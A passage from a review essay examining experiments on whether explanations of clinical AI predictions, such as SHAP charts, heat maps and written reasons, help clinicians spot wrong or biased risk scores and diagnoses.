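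A doctor who suspects under-reporting might remove the bar and add 0.6 to the total. This treats the child as average, when the true symptoms would add 1.5. If the display also showed the recorded value and the average, she could work out that each point was worth 0.3 and make the full correction. She would still have to get the true value from another source, such as an examination. Showing the inputs is most likely to help when the true value is already in the file, as it was during the Allegheny fault.

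**Missing context.** An input-level explanation has no bar for a circumstance that the model does not record. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) describes two hypothetical high-risk patients, Bert and Ernie, whose records are identical. Bert can't imagine life without bread and pasta, while Ernie eats meat at every meal. Their Shapley values are identical, so the standard explanation suggests the same change for both, though it may be much harder for one of them. The paper proposes including each patient's preferences in the calculation, which requires someone to find out what those preferences are.

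The list of inputs can still help a doctor avoid counting homelessness twice. If the bar for emergency visits is large, the score may already reflect part of the effect of homelessness, though the bar doesn't show how much.

Developers can add some context from outside the model. In *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023) added relevant passages from medical guidelines to explanations of kidney disease risk in people with diabetes. Clinicians ask questions that contributions alone do not answer, such as which of the patient's other conditions might affect the decision. A panel of four medical experts found the added information valuable. But guidelines describe patients in general, so a clinician could not learn from them why one man kept coming to the emergency department.

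The bars in an input-level explanation account for the model's prediction, but they don't show whether the model was trained to predict the right outcome. For the care management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, an accurate explanation would have shown why the model predicted a certain cost for a patient. It would not have shown that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same predicted costs. The algorithm did not use race, so Integrated Gradients, which always gives zero to an input the model ignores, would have shown no bar for it.

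Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactual explanations describe the relationships a system relies on, which need not hold in reality. A label stating that the score predicted costs would have given a doctor a better chance of noticing the mismatch between cost and illness than a bar chart of the inputs' contributions, however many inputs it showed.

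## Experiments with explanations of predictions from patient records

Many clinicians want to know what a prediction is based on. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant at two US hospitals that had introduced CONCERN. This system uses the way nurses document a patient's care to estimate the patient's risk of deteriorating. It shows a green, yellow or red circle for each patient, and a click opens a dashboard with the relative importance of five categories of input, such as what nurses wrote and how often they recorded vital signs. One physician wanted to see "the vital signs or the whatever that is making the score change".

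Some of the clinicians already had reasons to adjust the score. A physician recalled a patient whose circle had turned yellow because nurses were documenting a lot for reasons unrelated to deterioration. A nurse pointed out that a fast heart rate is generally abnormal but normal for a heart transplant patient. Some nurses said they had changed, or would change, what they recorded to bring the score closer to their own impression, much as some obstetricians entered a different race in the VBAC calculator.

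The clinicians mainly judged CONCERN's accuracy by whether its scores matched their own judgment. This is a poor test, because a score is most useful when it reveals something the clinician has missed. They also knew that the interviewer worked with the CONCERN team, so they may have held back criticism.

Not every clinician wants more detail. Nguyen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and development of a machine-learning-driven opioid overdose risk prediction tool*, showed draft alerts to primary care physicians in Florida. One physician saw little value in graphs of the risk and needed to know only that the patient was at high risk. A draft that described a risk as ten times higher drew the response "higher than what?" The same question applies to every bar in an input-level explanation, because each input's contribution is measured against a baseline.

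### Accepting more advice and telling right from wrong

An explanation can change how often clinicians follow a tool's advice overall (acceptance) and how much more often they follow right advice than wrong advice (discrimination). Suppose a tool recommends either treatment or no treatment, so that a doctor who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. The table compares two explanations, first where 20 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and then in a subgroup where 60 of every 100 are wrong.

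| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions, 20 wrong | Right decisions, 60 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 56 | 48 |
| Explanation that only raises acceptance | 80% | 80% | 68 | 44 |
| Explanation that improves discrimination | 70% | 30% | 70 | 70 |

The two explanations look almost equally good in the general population, but in the badly scored subgroup, the one that only raises acceptance leads to worse decisions than no explanation. Researchers can distinguish between them only if some of the advice in the experiment is wrong.

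*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) tested only correct advice. The researchers analysed the answers of 28 health workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read a patient's history and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, then saw a model's prediction and gave a second estimate. They saw the prediction alone for one patient, and for another they also saw which past diagnoses had influenced it and which absent diagnoses would have changed it if present. The order was randomly assigned.

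The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it. At 0.31, someone whose first estimate was 40% would move to about 59%. But the researchers had selected only patients for whom the model correctly predicted a heart attack, so the experiment measured how far participants accepted correct predictions, not whether they would have moved just as far towards a false alarm.

The measure of advice-taking is also rough. The model answered only yes or no, and the researchers counted yes as a prediction of 100%, which is higher than a sensible estimate for most patients. Their formula ignores the direction of each change, so someone who lowered an estimate after seeing a yes would also appear to have taken the advice.

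Participants did not report more trust in the system when they saw its explanation, or feel more confident in their estimates. Many found the explanation unsatisfactory, and one doctor said it made the decision longer and more arduous. Panigutti and colleagues suggest that people who rely more on a system whose explanations they dislike may be showing automation bias. The participants' ratings would not have shown how much the explanation changed their estimates.

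### Wrong recommendations for antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues describe an August 2019 experiment in which 220 US clinicians, 89% of them in psychiatry, were asked to choose an antidepressant in each of 17 short written cases. Five cases came without advice. The other 12 each came with a recommendation that was supposedly from a machine-learning model but that the researchers had prepared. Eight of these recommendations were right and four were wrong.

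Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair choice (0.5) or the best choice (1). A clinician's score was the rating the specialists most often gave the drug that clinician chose. A wrong recommendation put a poor choice at the top of a list of five drugs. In one case, the top drug was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The written case mentioned the heart disease, so clinicians had the information they needed to reject the advice, and the other four drugs on the list were reasonable alternatives.

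Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes. Others listed four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed, or gave prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Without advice, clinicians scored 0.357 on average. The table gives their scores with advice. The last column is calculated from the other two and accounts for right recommendations being twice as common as wrong ones.

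| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Aspects of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

Clinicians scored lowest when a wrong recommendation came with aspects of the patient's history. This score was significantly lower than the score without advice, but not significantly lower than the score for wrong recommendations with no explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that listing the inputs failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but only weak evidence that the list did further harm.

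The same explanation also had the highest score for right recommendations, by a tiny margin. This pattern would appear if clinicians accepted more advice, whether right or wrong. Had they become better at telling right advice from wrong, their scores with wrong recommendations would have been higher too. But the differences between explanations are small enough to be due to chance, so the pattern is only suggestive.

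No type of advice helped the clinicians much. They averaged 0.356 with advice, almost exactly what they scored alone. Always taking the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, so they ignored a lot of good advice. Wrong recommendations lowered the average score by 0.058. Right ones raised it by only 0.027, which could be due to chance, even though scores had much more room to rise than to fall.

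Clinicians rated correct recommendations as slightly more helpful than incorrect ones (3.52 against 3.40 out of 5). But helpfulness ratings predicted behaviour poorly. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% of those who were not at all familiar with it. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful, and to be more confident and less accurate.

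Clinicians might do better with a tool they use every day. A psychiatrist could learn, for example, that it tends to fail to account for heart disease. Jacobs and colleagues told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, so that they wouldn't form a view of how reliable the advice was. The experiment tested responses to wrong recommendations for individual patients, but not to errors that recur in a subgroup or to facts that the model lacked.

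### Deciding which advice is wrong

Researchers who deliberately give clinicians wrong advice need a standard for what is right, which can be hard to find in intensive care. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in six simulated scenarios. Their first prescriptions varied widely, although everyone had the same information about each patient. After seeing an AI system's recommendation, they changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%).

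Some of the recommendations were unsafe, so changing a dose in response could be an improvement or a mistake. A rate that combines safe and unsafe advice measures how much the advice influenced physicians, but it is a poor measure of how well they told safe advice from unsafe. The researchers found no significant correlation between how unusual a physician's first doses were and how likely the physician was to accept unsafe advice.

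Doctors who would each prescribe a different dose may still agree that a particular dose is unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulation in which physicians examined a mannequin, reviewed the patient's data and then prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for the next hour. Three doctors on the research team designed six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When the team piloted the cases on other doctors, 93% of ratings matched those of the three designers on whether the dosing advice was safe. A dose that is clearly unsafe for one patient is a useful test of vigilance, but it is much easier to notice than a risk score that is a few points too low throughout a subgroup.

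### A score that lacked the decisive fact

The experiment closest to Meehl's broken-leg example used CORONET, a tool that helps clinicians decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. It scores each patient from 0 to 3 for expected severity and recommends discharge if the score is below 1. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 clinicians to decide whether to admit or discharge ten fictitious patients.

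For the first five patients, clinicians saw the score and the recommendation. For the other five, they also saw two charts. One used SHAP to show how much each input had pushed the score towards admission or discharge. The other plotted the scores and outcomes of the patients used to develop the model, so clinicians could see that some patients with low scores had died.

In each set of five, one patient needed admission for a reason that CORONET does not account for. A man in the first set had received chemotherapy three days earlier and developed kidney problems and tumour lysis syndrome, a dangerous reaction to the rapid breakdown of cancer cells. A woman in the second set needed admission because of her recent chemotherapy. CORONET recommended discharge for both. The written cases included the facts that CORONET lacked, so the experiment tested whether clinicians would use them to override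 the tool.

Fifteen of the 23 clinicians (65%) wrongly discharged the man, whose case came with the score alone, and 11 (48%) wrongly discharged the woman, whose case came with the explanation. The explanation may not have caused this difference, since it is only four people and the clinicians saw different patients in a fixed order. The woman's case may have been easier, or the clinicians may have become more careful with practice.

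Clinicians followed CORONET's recommendation about 87% of the time when it was right. They followed the two wrong recommendations 57% of the time combined, even though they could see the reason to reject them. The experiment had no condition without the tool, so some clinicians might have sent these patients home even without its advice.

The SHAP chart covered only the model's inputs, so at best a clinician might have noticed that none of the bars reflected the cancer emergency. CORONET's score may also have been correct in indicating mild COVID-19 but still a bad reason to discharge these patients.

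Before the experiment, 20 of the 23 clinicians said they wanted to know which inputs contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. Afterwards, 13 said the explanations had not changed their understanding of when and why the model gave wrong recommendations, and four said they understood this less well than before.

Wysocki and colleagues also measured how long each decision took. The table gives the median times.

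| | Score alone | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Clinician disagreed with the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

They interpret the quicker agreement as a sign that explanations reassure clinicians who already agree with the tool, and the slower disagreement as a sign that explanations make those who disagree think harder, which could reduce automation bias. However, the increase from 61 to 84 seconds was not statistically significant. Clinicians had also had five cases of practice before they saw explanations, and 12 of the disagreements in the second set concerned the woman with recent chemotherapy, whose case may have taken longer to judge. Time spent is also an indirect measure of critical thinking about the advice.

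### Real and shuffled explanations for insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether the content of an explanation matters. The experiment used a system at a Shanghai hospital that recommends insulin doses for inpatients with type 2 diabetes. The system can show the ten most important reasons for a dose, including the combined effects of pairs of inputs.

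Eight doctors reviewed 40 cases three times, at least a week apart. They first chose doses without a recommendation, then with a recommended dose, and finally with the recommended dose and its explanation. Three specialists had agreed on a reference dose for each case.

| | Doctor alone | With recommended dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the specialists' dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
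| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Doctors were significantly more accurate with the dose and explanation than they had been alone. But adding the explanation reduced their error only from 1.01 to 0.89 units, which was not statistically significant, and the doctors were seeing the cases for the third time. The improvement in accuracy was mostly among the four junior doctors. The senior doctors became more confident too, but their accuracy changed little.

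In ten cases, He and colleagues kept the recommended dose but shuffled the explanation, so that each contribution appeared next to the wrong input. Experts checked that none of the shuffled items made sense by chance, and the researchers did not tell the doctors about the change. The researchers did not deliberately include any wrong doses, so this part of the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped doctors to spot them.

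When the explanations were shuffled, their benefit shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. The doctors must have paid some attention to the content, because shuffled explanations should have worked just as well if explanations helped only by making the system look more trustworthy.

It is harder to tell whether the doctors responded sensibly, because He and colleagues combined accuracy and confidence into a single measure of benefit. A lower value could mean that doctors chose worse doses, felt less sure, or both. A doctor who sees a nonsensical reason for a dose should feel less sure. But the recommended dose had not changed, so a doctor who moved away from it because of the explanation might have been rejecting good advice. The experiment also tested the reverse of the problem with a miscalibrated score, where the prediction is wrong but the explanation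 accurately describes how the model produced it.

Another difficulty is that He and colleagues had adjusted the real explanations to fit medical knowledge. The previous day, one patient's insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3, and his blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. The researchers added a constraint, and the revised explanation showed the combination raising the dose. After several rounds of such changes, the share of items that experts judged correct in input, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

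These constraints changed the explanation but not the model. If the model had lowered the dose because of that combination, the original explanation was accurate, and a doctor could have used it to find and correct the error. The revised explanation would hide the error by giving a sensible reason. A senior doctor quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said that a plausible explanation would make them rethink their own view. That is useful when the model is right, but if developers select explanations for plausibility, doctors may also abandon a correct judgement for a wrong prediction.

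### Comparing three kinds of explanation

Brown and colleagues tested the displays of input contributions, counterfactuals and rules described in the previous section on 39 nurses and physicians at two US academic medical centres. Each participant reviewed five synthetic patients and was told that the model had identified all of them as at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care. Participants chose the five inputs they thought best indicated this risk, and could revise the list after seeing each explanation.

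Participants also rated whether each explanation had increased their trust in the prediction and their understanding of the model. In the table, 0 means neutral, 1 means "agree somewhat" and 2 means "agree strongly".

| | Input contributions | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Average number of changes to the list of inputs | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

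Input contributions had the largest effect on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant after adjustment for factors such as the order of the explanations. The differences were modest, with average ratings between neutral and "agree somewhat". When participants rated each type of explanation again at the end of the study, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

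Brown and colleagues recommend that developers give priority to input contributions. This is reasonable if the aim is to give clinicians what they like, but the study does not show that contributions help them make better decisions. The researchers built all five cases to be high-risk, and a clinician confirmed that they looked high-risk, so greater trust was always appropriate. Participants never had to recognise a false alarm or a patient the model had missed. The changes to the lists are also ambiguous, because there was no correct list to compare them with. A participant who moved oxygen supply to the top may have learned something about the patient or just deferred to the chart.

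Thirty of the 39 clinicians preferred to see only the few most important inputs, which could leave out the one a doctor doubts and would need to see to correct the score. Eighteen wanted to see more than one type of explanation together, which might help more because a doctor could use the contributions to find a suspicious input, then use a counterfactual that changes only that input to see its effect.

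### Adding clinical context

An explanation can also include information from outside the model. Chari and colleagues added passages from medical guidelines to explanations of kidney disease risk. They started from questions that doctors ask, such as why the risk mattered and what a patient's A1C (a measure of average blood glucose over the previous few months) was at the time of the prediction.

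The question about A1C illustrates how added context could support a correction. The model predicted whether someone newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes would develop chronic kidney disease within a year, using only diagnoses, age group and sex. A doctor who saw a very high A1C next to the score would have reason to think the risk was higher than predicted, but she would still have to judge by how much.

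Chari and colleagues generated answers to 175 questions of five types and asked four medical experts to review the results for 20 typical patients. The experts thought that less experienced primary care doctors would benefit most. Their favourable opinions are a reason to test whether the added information helps, but the review did not compare doctors' decisions with and without it, or include deliberately wrong predictions. CORONET also suggests that doctors may have the missing information in front of them and still not act on it.

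### Subgroup errors

None of these explanation experiments tested a score that was wrong for a particular subgroup. The table sets out what each one did test.

| Study | Wrong predictions or recommendations | Errors in a subgroup | Information the model lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | Yes, 4 of 12 | No | No |
| Panigutti and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Wysocki and colleagues | Yes, 2 of 10 | No | Yes, in the same 2 cases |
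| He and colleagues | None planted, but 10 cases had shuffled explanations | No | No |
| Brown and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Chari and colleagues | No | No | Added to the display, without a test of decisions |

Jacobs and colleagues gave all their patients ages between 33 and 43 so that age would not affect the results, which made it easier to isolate the effect of the advice. To study subgroup errors, researchers would have to vary a characteristic such as race or housing status together with the accuracy of the score.

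The two CORONET cases are the nearest substitute, since a clinician who knows that a patient is homeless may also have a fact that the score lacks. But recent chemotherapy can be decisive on its own, unlike most social circumstances, and the participants were used to treating people with cancer. If about half of clinicians missed a decisive reason to override the tool, there is little reason to assume they would correctly make a finer adjustment for social circumstances.

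One physician in the CONCERN interviews raised the possibility of subgroup errors and wanted studies of whether the system was "systemically racist or classist", to make sure it was fair to all populations. The dashboard explains one patient's score at a time, so clinicians could not use it to check for such bias.

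## Experiments with explanations of predictions from medical images

Researchers have also tested explanations of predictions made from X-rays, brain scans, ultrasound images and photographs of skin. Most risk scores use patient records rather than images, but one of these experiments is the closest test so far of whether an explanation can expose a systematic error in a subgroup of patients. In that experiment, researchers trained models to make mistakes about patients because of their age or weight, and showed clinicians which parts of the X-ray the models had relied on.

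### Highlighted regions and named inputs

A saliency map, or heat map, is the image equivalent of a bar chart of inputs. It colours the regions that influenced a prediction. Many methods calculate how much the prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. Nicolson and colleagues point out that such a map doesn't show what in a region influenced the prediction. If the map highlights the lower part of a lung, a doctor has to work out whether the prediction was based on fluid, a rib or the edge of the heart.

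A named input is easier to interpret. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that used hospital records to predict deaths in intensive care. In that model, a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. A doctor who sees "priest's visit" listed as an input can tell why it predicts death, and why the prediction could fail if priests began to visit patients for other reasons.

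A heat map is also less useful for correcting a prediction, because the colours usually show which regions mattered most but not how many points each one added to the score. A doctor who distrusts a region therefore doesn't know how much to subtract. As a result, the image experiments mostly test whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions rather than adjust them.

### Models biased by age and weight

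In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. As in the team's later experiment on withheld predictions, clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure. The evidence included a chest X-ray.

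Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and then six with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six patients, and deliberately biased models did so for the other three. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in patients 80 or older. Its heat map highlighted features such as low bone density. Another predicted heart failure in overweight patients, and its heat map highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*.

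Without AI, clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell from that baseline, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

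The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased models, and the confidence interval for this recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have had no effect, reduced accuracy slightly, or recovered more than half of the loss. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been less accurate than without AI.

The Hospitalist reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. That would happen if, for example, they accepted a high pneumonia score for an 85-year-old whose only problem was heart failure.

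Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice when the model focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, which the explanations were meant to make obvious. But clinicians may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased based on patient demographics, and that only 31.6% had used a clinical decision support tool before. The result therefore mostly applies to people with no prior reason to distrust the model. Clinicians who already suspected it of misjudging older patients might have made better use of the heat map.

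In one respect, these clinicians had an easier task than a doctor with a miscalibrated risk score. If a model gives every patient over 80 a high pneumonia score, the score cannot help a doctor identify which of them have pneumonia, so she loses nothing by ignoring it and doesn't need to estimate a correction.

It is hard to know whether a named input would have worked better. A bar labelled "age" would have told clinicians that the model was using the patient's age, which they instead had to infer from the highlighted bones. But pneumonia is more common in old age, so the bar might have looked reasonable, and it would not have shown that the model gave age far too much weight. The highlighted bones at least looked wrong to anyone who understood the map.

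### Why neurosurgeons could not identify the wrong predictions

A heat map might be more useful to specialists who read that kind of image every day. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, between October 2021 and February 2022. The neurosurgeons looked at MRI scans of 25 patients with a glioma, a type of brain tumour, and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the highest grade, or a lower grade. They judged each scan first alone, then after seeing a model's prediction, and again after seeing a heat map of the regions behind that prediction. The model classified 22 of the 25 scans correctly.

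The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the colour map. The first increase was statistically significant, but the second was not (P = 0.35). The table separates the decisions by whether the model was right, using counts from Jin and colleagues.

| Surgeons' correct answers | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and colour map |
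|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (670 decisions) | 86% | 91% | 92% |
| Model wrong (89 decisions) | 56% | 47% | 48% |

When the model was wrong, its prediction led surgeons to change eight correct answers to wrong ones, and the colour map hardly helped. After seeing the map, they corrected three answers on which they had wrongly agreed with the model, but changed two other answers from right to wrong.

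The researchers had compared 16 methods of making colour maps and chosen the one that most accurately reflected the model's decision process, so the failure is unlikely to be due to an unusually poor method. They attribute it to the maps showing where important features were without describing them or explaining why they pointed to a particular grade. One surgeon wondered whether a highlighted area was dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, but the map did not highlight a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere. Another saw colour well outside the tumour and could not tell why.

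Surgeons also rated how closely each map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. Among the paper's four examples, one map for a correct prediction scored only 3.1, while one for a wrong prediction scored 6.7, although the researchers question the recorded grade of that second tumour. A surgeon who judged predictions by how sensible their maps looked would have been misled in both cases.

All the surgeons saw the colour map last, after answering twice, so some may have been reluctant to change their minds again. The study may underestimate the effect a map could have if it appeared with the prediction. In practice, though, many surgeons might not look at the map. Before showing each map, the researchers asked whether the surgeon wanted to see it, and two-thirds of the surgeons said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. They were more likely to say yes when they disagreed with the model,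 so a surgeon who made the same mistake as the model would often miss the chance to notice it.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* presents a system that gives written reasons and marks the relevant regions of the skin. Dermatologists trusted it more, and were more confident in their diagnoses, than when they used AI without explanations. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), also reports improved accuracy. Greater trust is only useful when the system is right, so it also matters how written reasons affect clinicians when it is wrong.

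### Similar images, heat maps and written reasons for skin diagnoses

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation for right and wrong predictions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title (Columbia DBMI, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*). The participants were 623 people with no medical background and 153 primary care physicians, who each looked at 12 images.

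The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays, all of which showed the AI's prediction. One added only the AI's confidence, and the others added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or written reasons. GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images, wrote plausible reasons for whatever diagnosis the AI had predicted, so the reasons did not show how the AI had reached it.

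The lay participants had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and the AI classified 10 of their 12 images correctly. The participants' overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help. The table shows the change in accuracy for each display, in percentage points.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
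| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This would be expected if explanations made people accept more advice without helping them judge it. In one case, the AI mistook an abnormal but benign mole for a melanoma, and the written reasons cited the mole's asymmetry, which a lay reader had little basis to question.

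Written reasons still gave the largest overall improvement, because the AI was right five times out of six. But if clinicians responded the same way in a subgroup where the AI was wrong half the time, their accuracy would fall by about 4 points with written reasons and 3 points without any explanation.

The physicians had a harder task, which was to type up to three possible diagnoses for each image. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases without the AI, and its help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points for physicians who saw only the prediction and its confidence, and 17.7 points for those who saw written reasons, which was the smallest gain of the four groups. The difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance.

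When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the displays. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training. This may be true, but the physicians' initial diagnoses were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. If a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, their accuracy would stay the same even though they had followed the AI.

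A comparison with 320 medical students better supports the idea that expertise protects against wrong advice. The students did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, though wrong advice also misled some physicians. The researchers also varied whether participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Some physicians were right only on cases where the AI was right. When the AI's diagnosis came first, the share of such physicians rose most among those given written reasons, by 19 percentage points.

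Written reasons did have one advantage, which was that physicians' confidence was more closely related to their accuracy than it was without AI, so they had a better idea of when they might be wrong. A doctor who suspects she is wrong could ask for a second opinion, even if she could not correct the diagnosis herself.

### Results by skin tone

Half of the images in the skin study showed lighter skin and half darker skin. Without AI, lay participants were about 3 percentage points more accurate on lighter skin, and with AI the gap shrank to just under 2 points. Among physicians, the gap shrank from 4.6 to 2.9 points.

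Explanations are probably not the reason. Xu and colleagues trained the model for the lay task to perform about equally well across skin tones, and the gap in its accuracy was only 2.1 points. The physicians' model had a larger gap of 5.6 points, but it was much more accurate than the physicians, so its advice could still help on both lighter and darker skin. The researchers did not test a model that was badly wrong for darker skin or measure whether participants gave its advice less weight there.

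Less accurate advice may widen diagnostic disparities between skin tones. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which a system with 84% accuracy reduced these disparities among primary care physicians, while one with 47% accuracy increased them. Physicians may be more likely to accept wrong advice about darker skin because they find those cases harder. If so, clinicians would be least able to catch the AI's errors in a subgroup they already diagnose less well.

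### The same explanations for ten different clinicians

Averages can also hide large differences between clinicians. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate gestational age by eye from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart. The participants first worked alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, which compared parts of the image with similar parts of images the model had learned from.

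The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to adopt its estimates.

With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate. The largest improvement was 7.1 days and the largest decline was 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some of this variation would probably have occurred anyway, but how much is unknown because nobody repeated the task without explanations.

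Reliance rose slightly and trust fell, but neither change was significant. The average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1.

The explanations also did not clearly make reliance more appropriate. Clinicians relied on the model appropriately, moving towards its prediction when it was better than theirs and not when it was worse, for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them. In the last stage, they relied on the model too little more than twice as often as they relied on it too much.

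Neither the clinicians' experience nor their earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit. But those who said afterwards that the explanations were helpful tended to be the ones who had improved. One clinician, whose error rose by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". With only ten participants, this is weak evidence that clinicians can tell when an explanation helps them. By contrast, a study by Nagendran and colleagues, which Nicolson and colleagues cite, found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescribing.

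### How many image studies test for wrong predictions

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, with a search that ended in November 2025. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 reported an increase, and of the 34 that explicitly measured the quality of decisions, 23 reported an improvement.

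The figure for decisions probably exaggerates the benefit of explanations. The reviewers count the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although they acknowledge elsewhere that the prediction alone produced nearly all of it. They also describe a study in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses.

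Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Explanations helped in two studies, hurt in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one. In one of the two studies where they hurt, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases even when the researchers had chosen cases that it misclassified. In the other, more detailed explanations made breast cancer diagnoses less accurate.

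Both successful studies used displays designed to prevent over-reliance. One gave clinicians contrasting explanations, with reasons both to accept and to doubt a diagnosis. The standard heat map shows only the regions behind the model's prediction, so clinicians have to find evidence against it themselves.

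## Why explanations often fail to reveal a wrong score

In the United States, some software that helps clinicians make decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device, provided clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives its current guidance on the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

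An explanation computed after the model is trained, such as a SHAP chart, is an obvious way to show clinicians the basis of a prediction. But if clinicians can't use it to find wrong predictions, the exemption removes one safeguard without replacing it.

### What FDA expects clinicians to review

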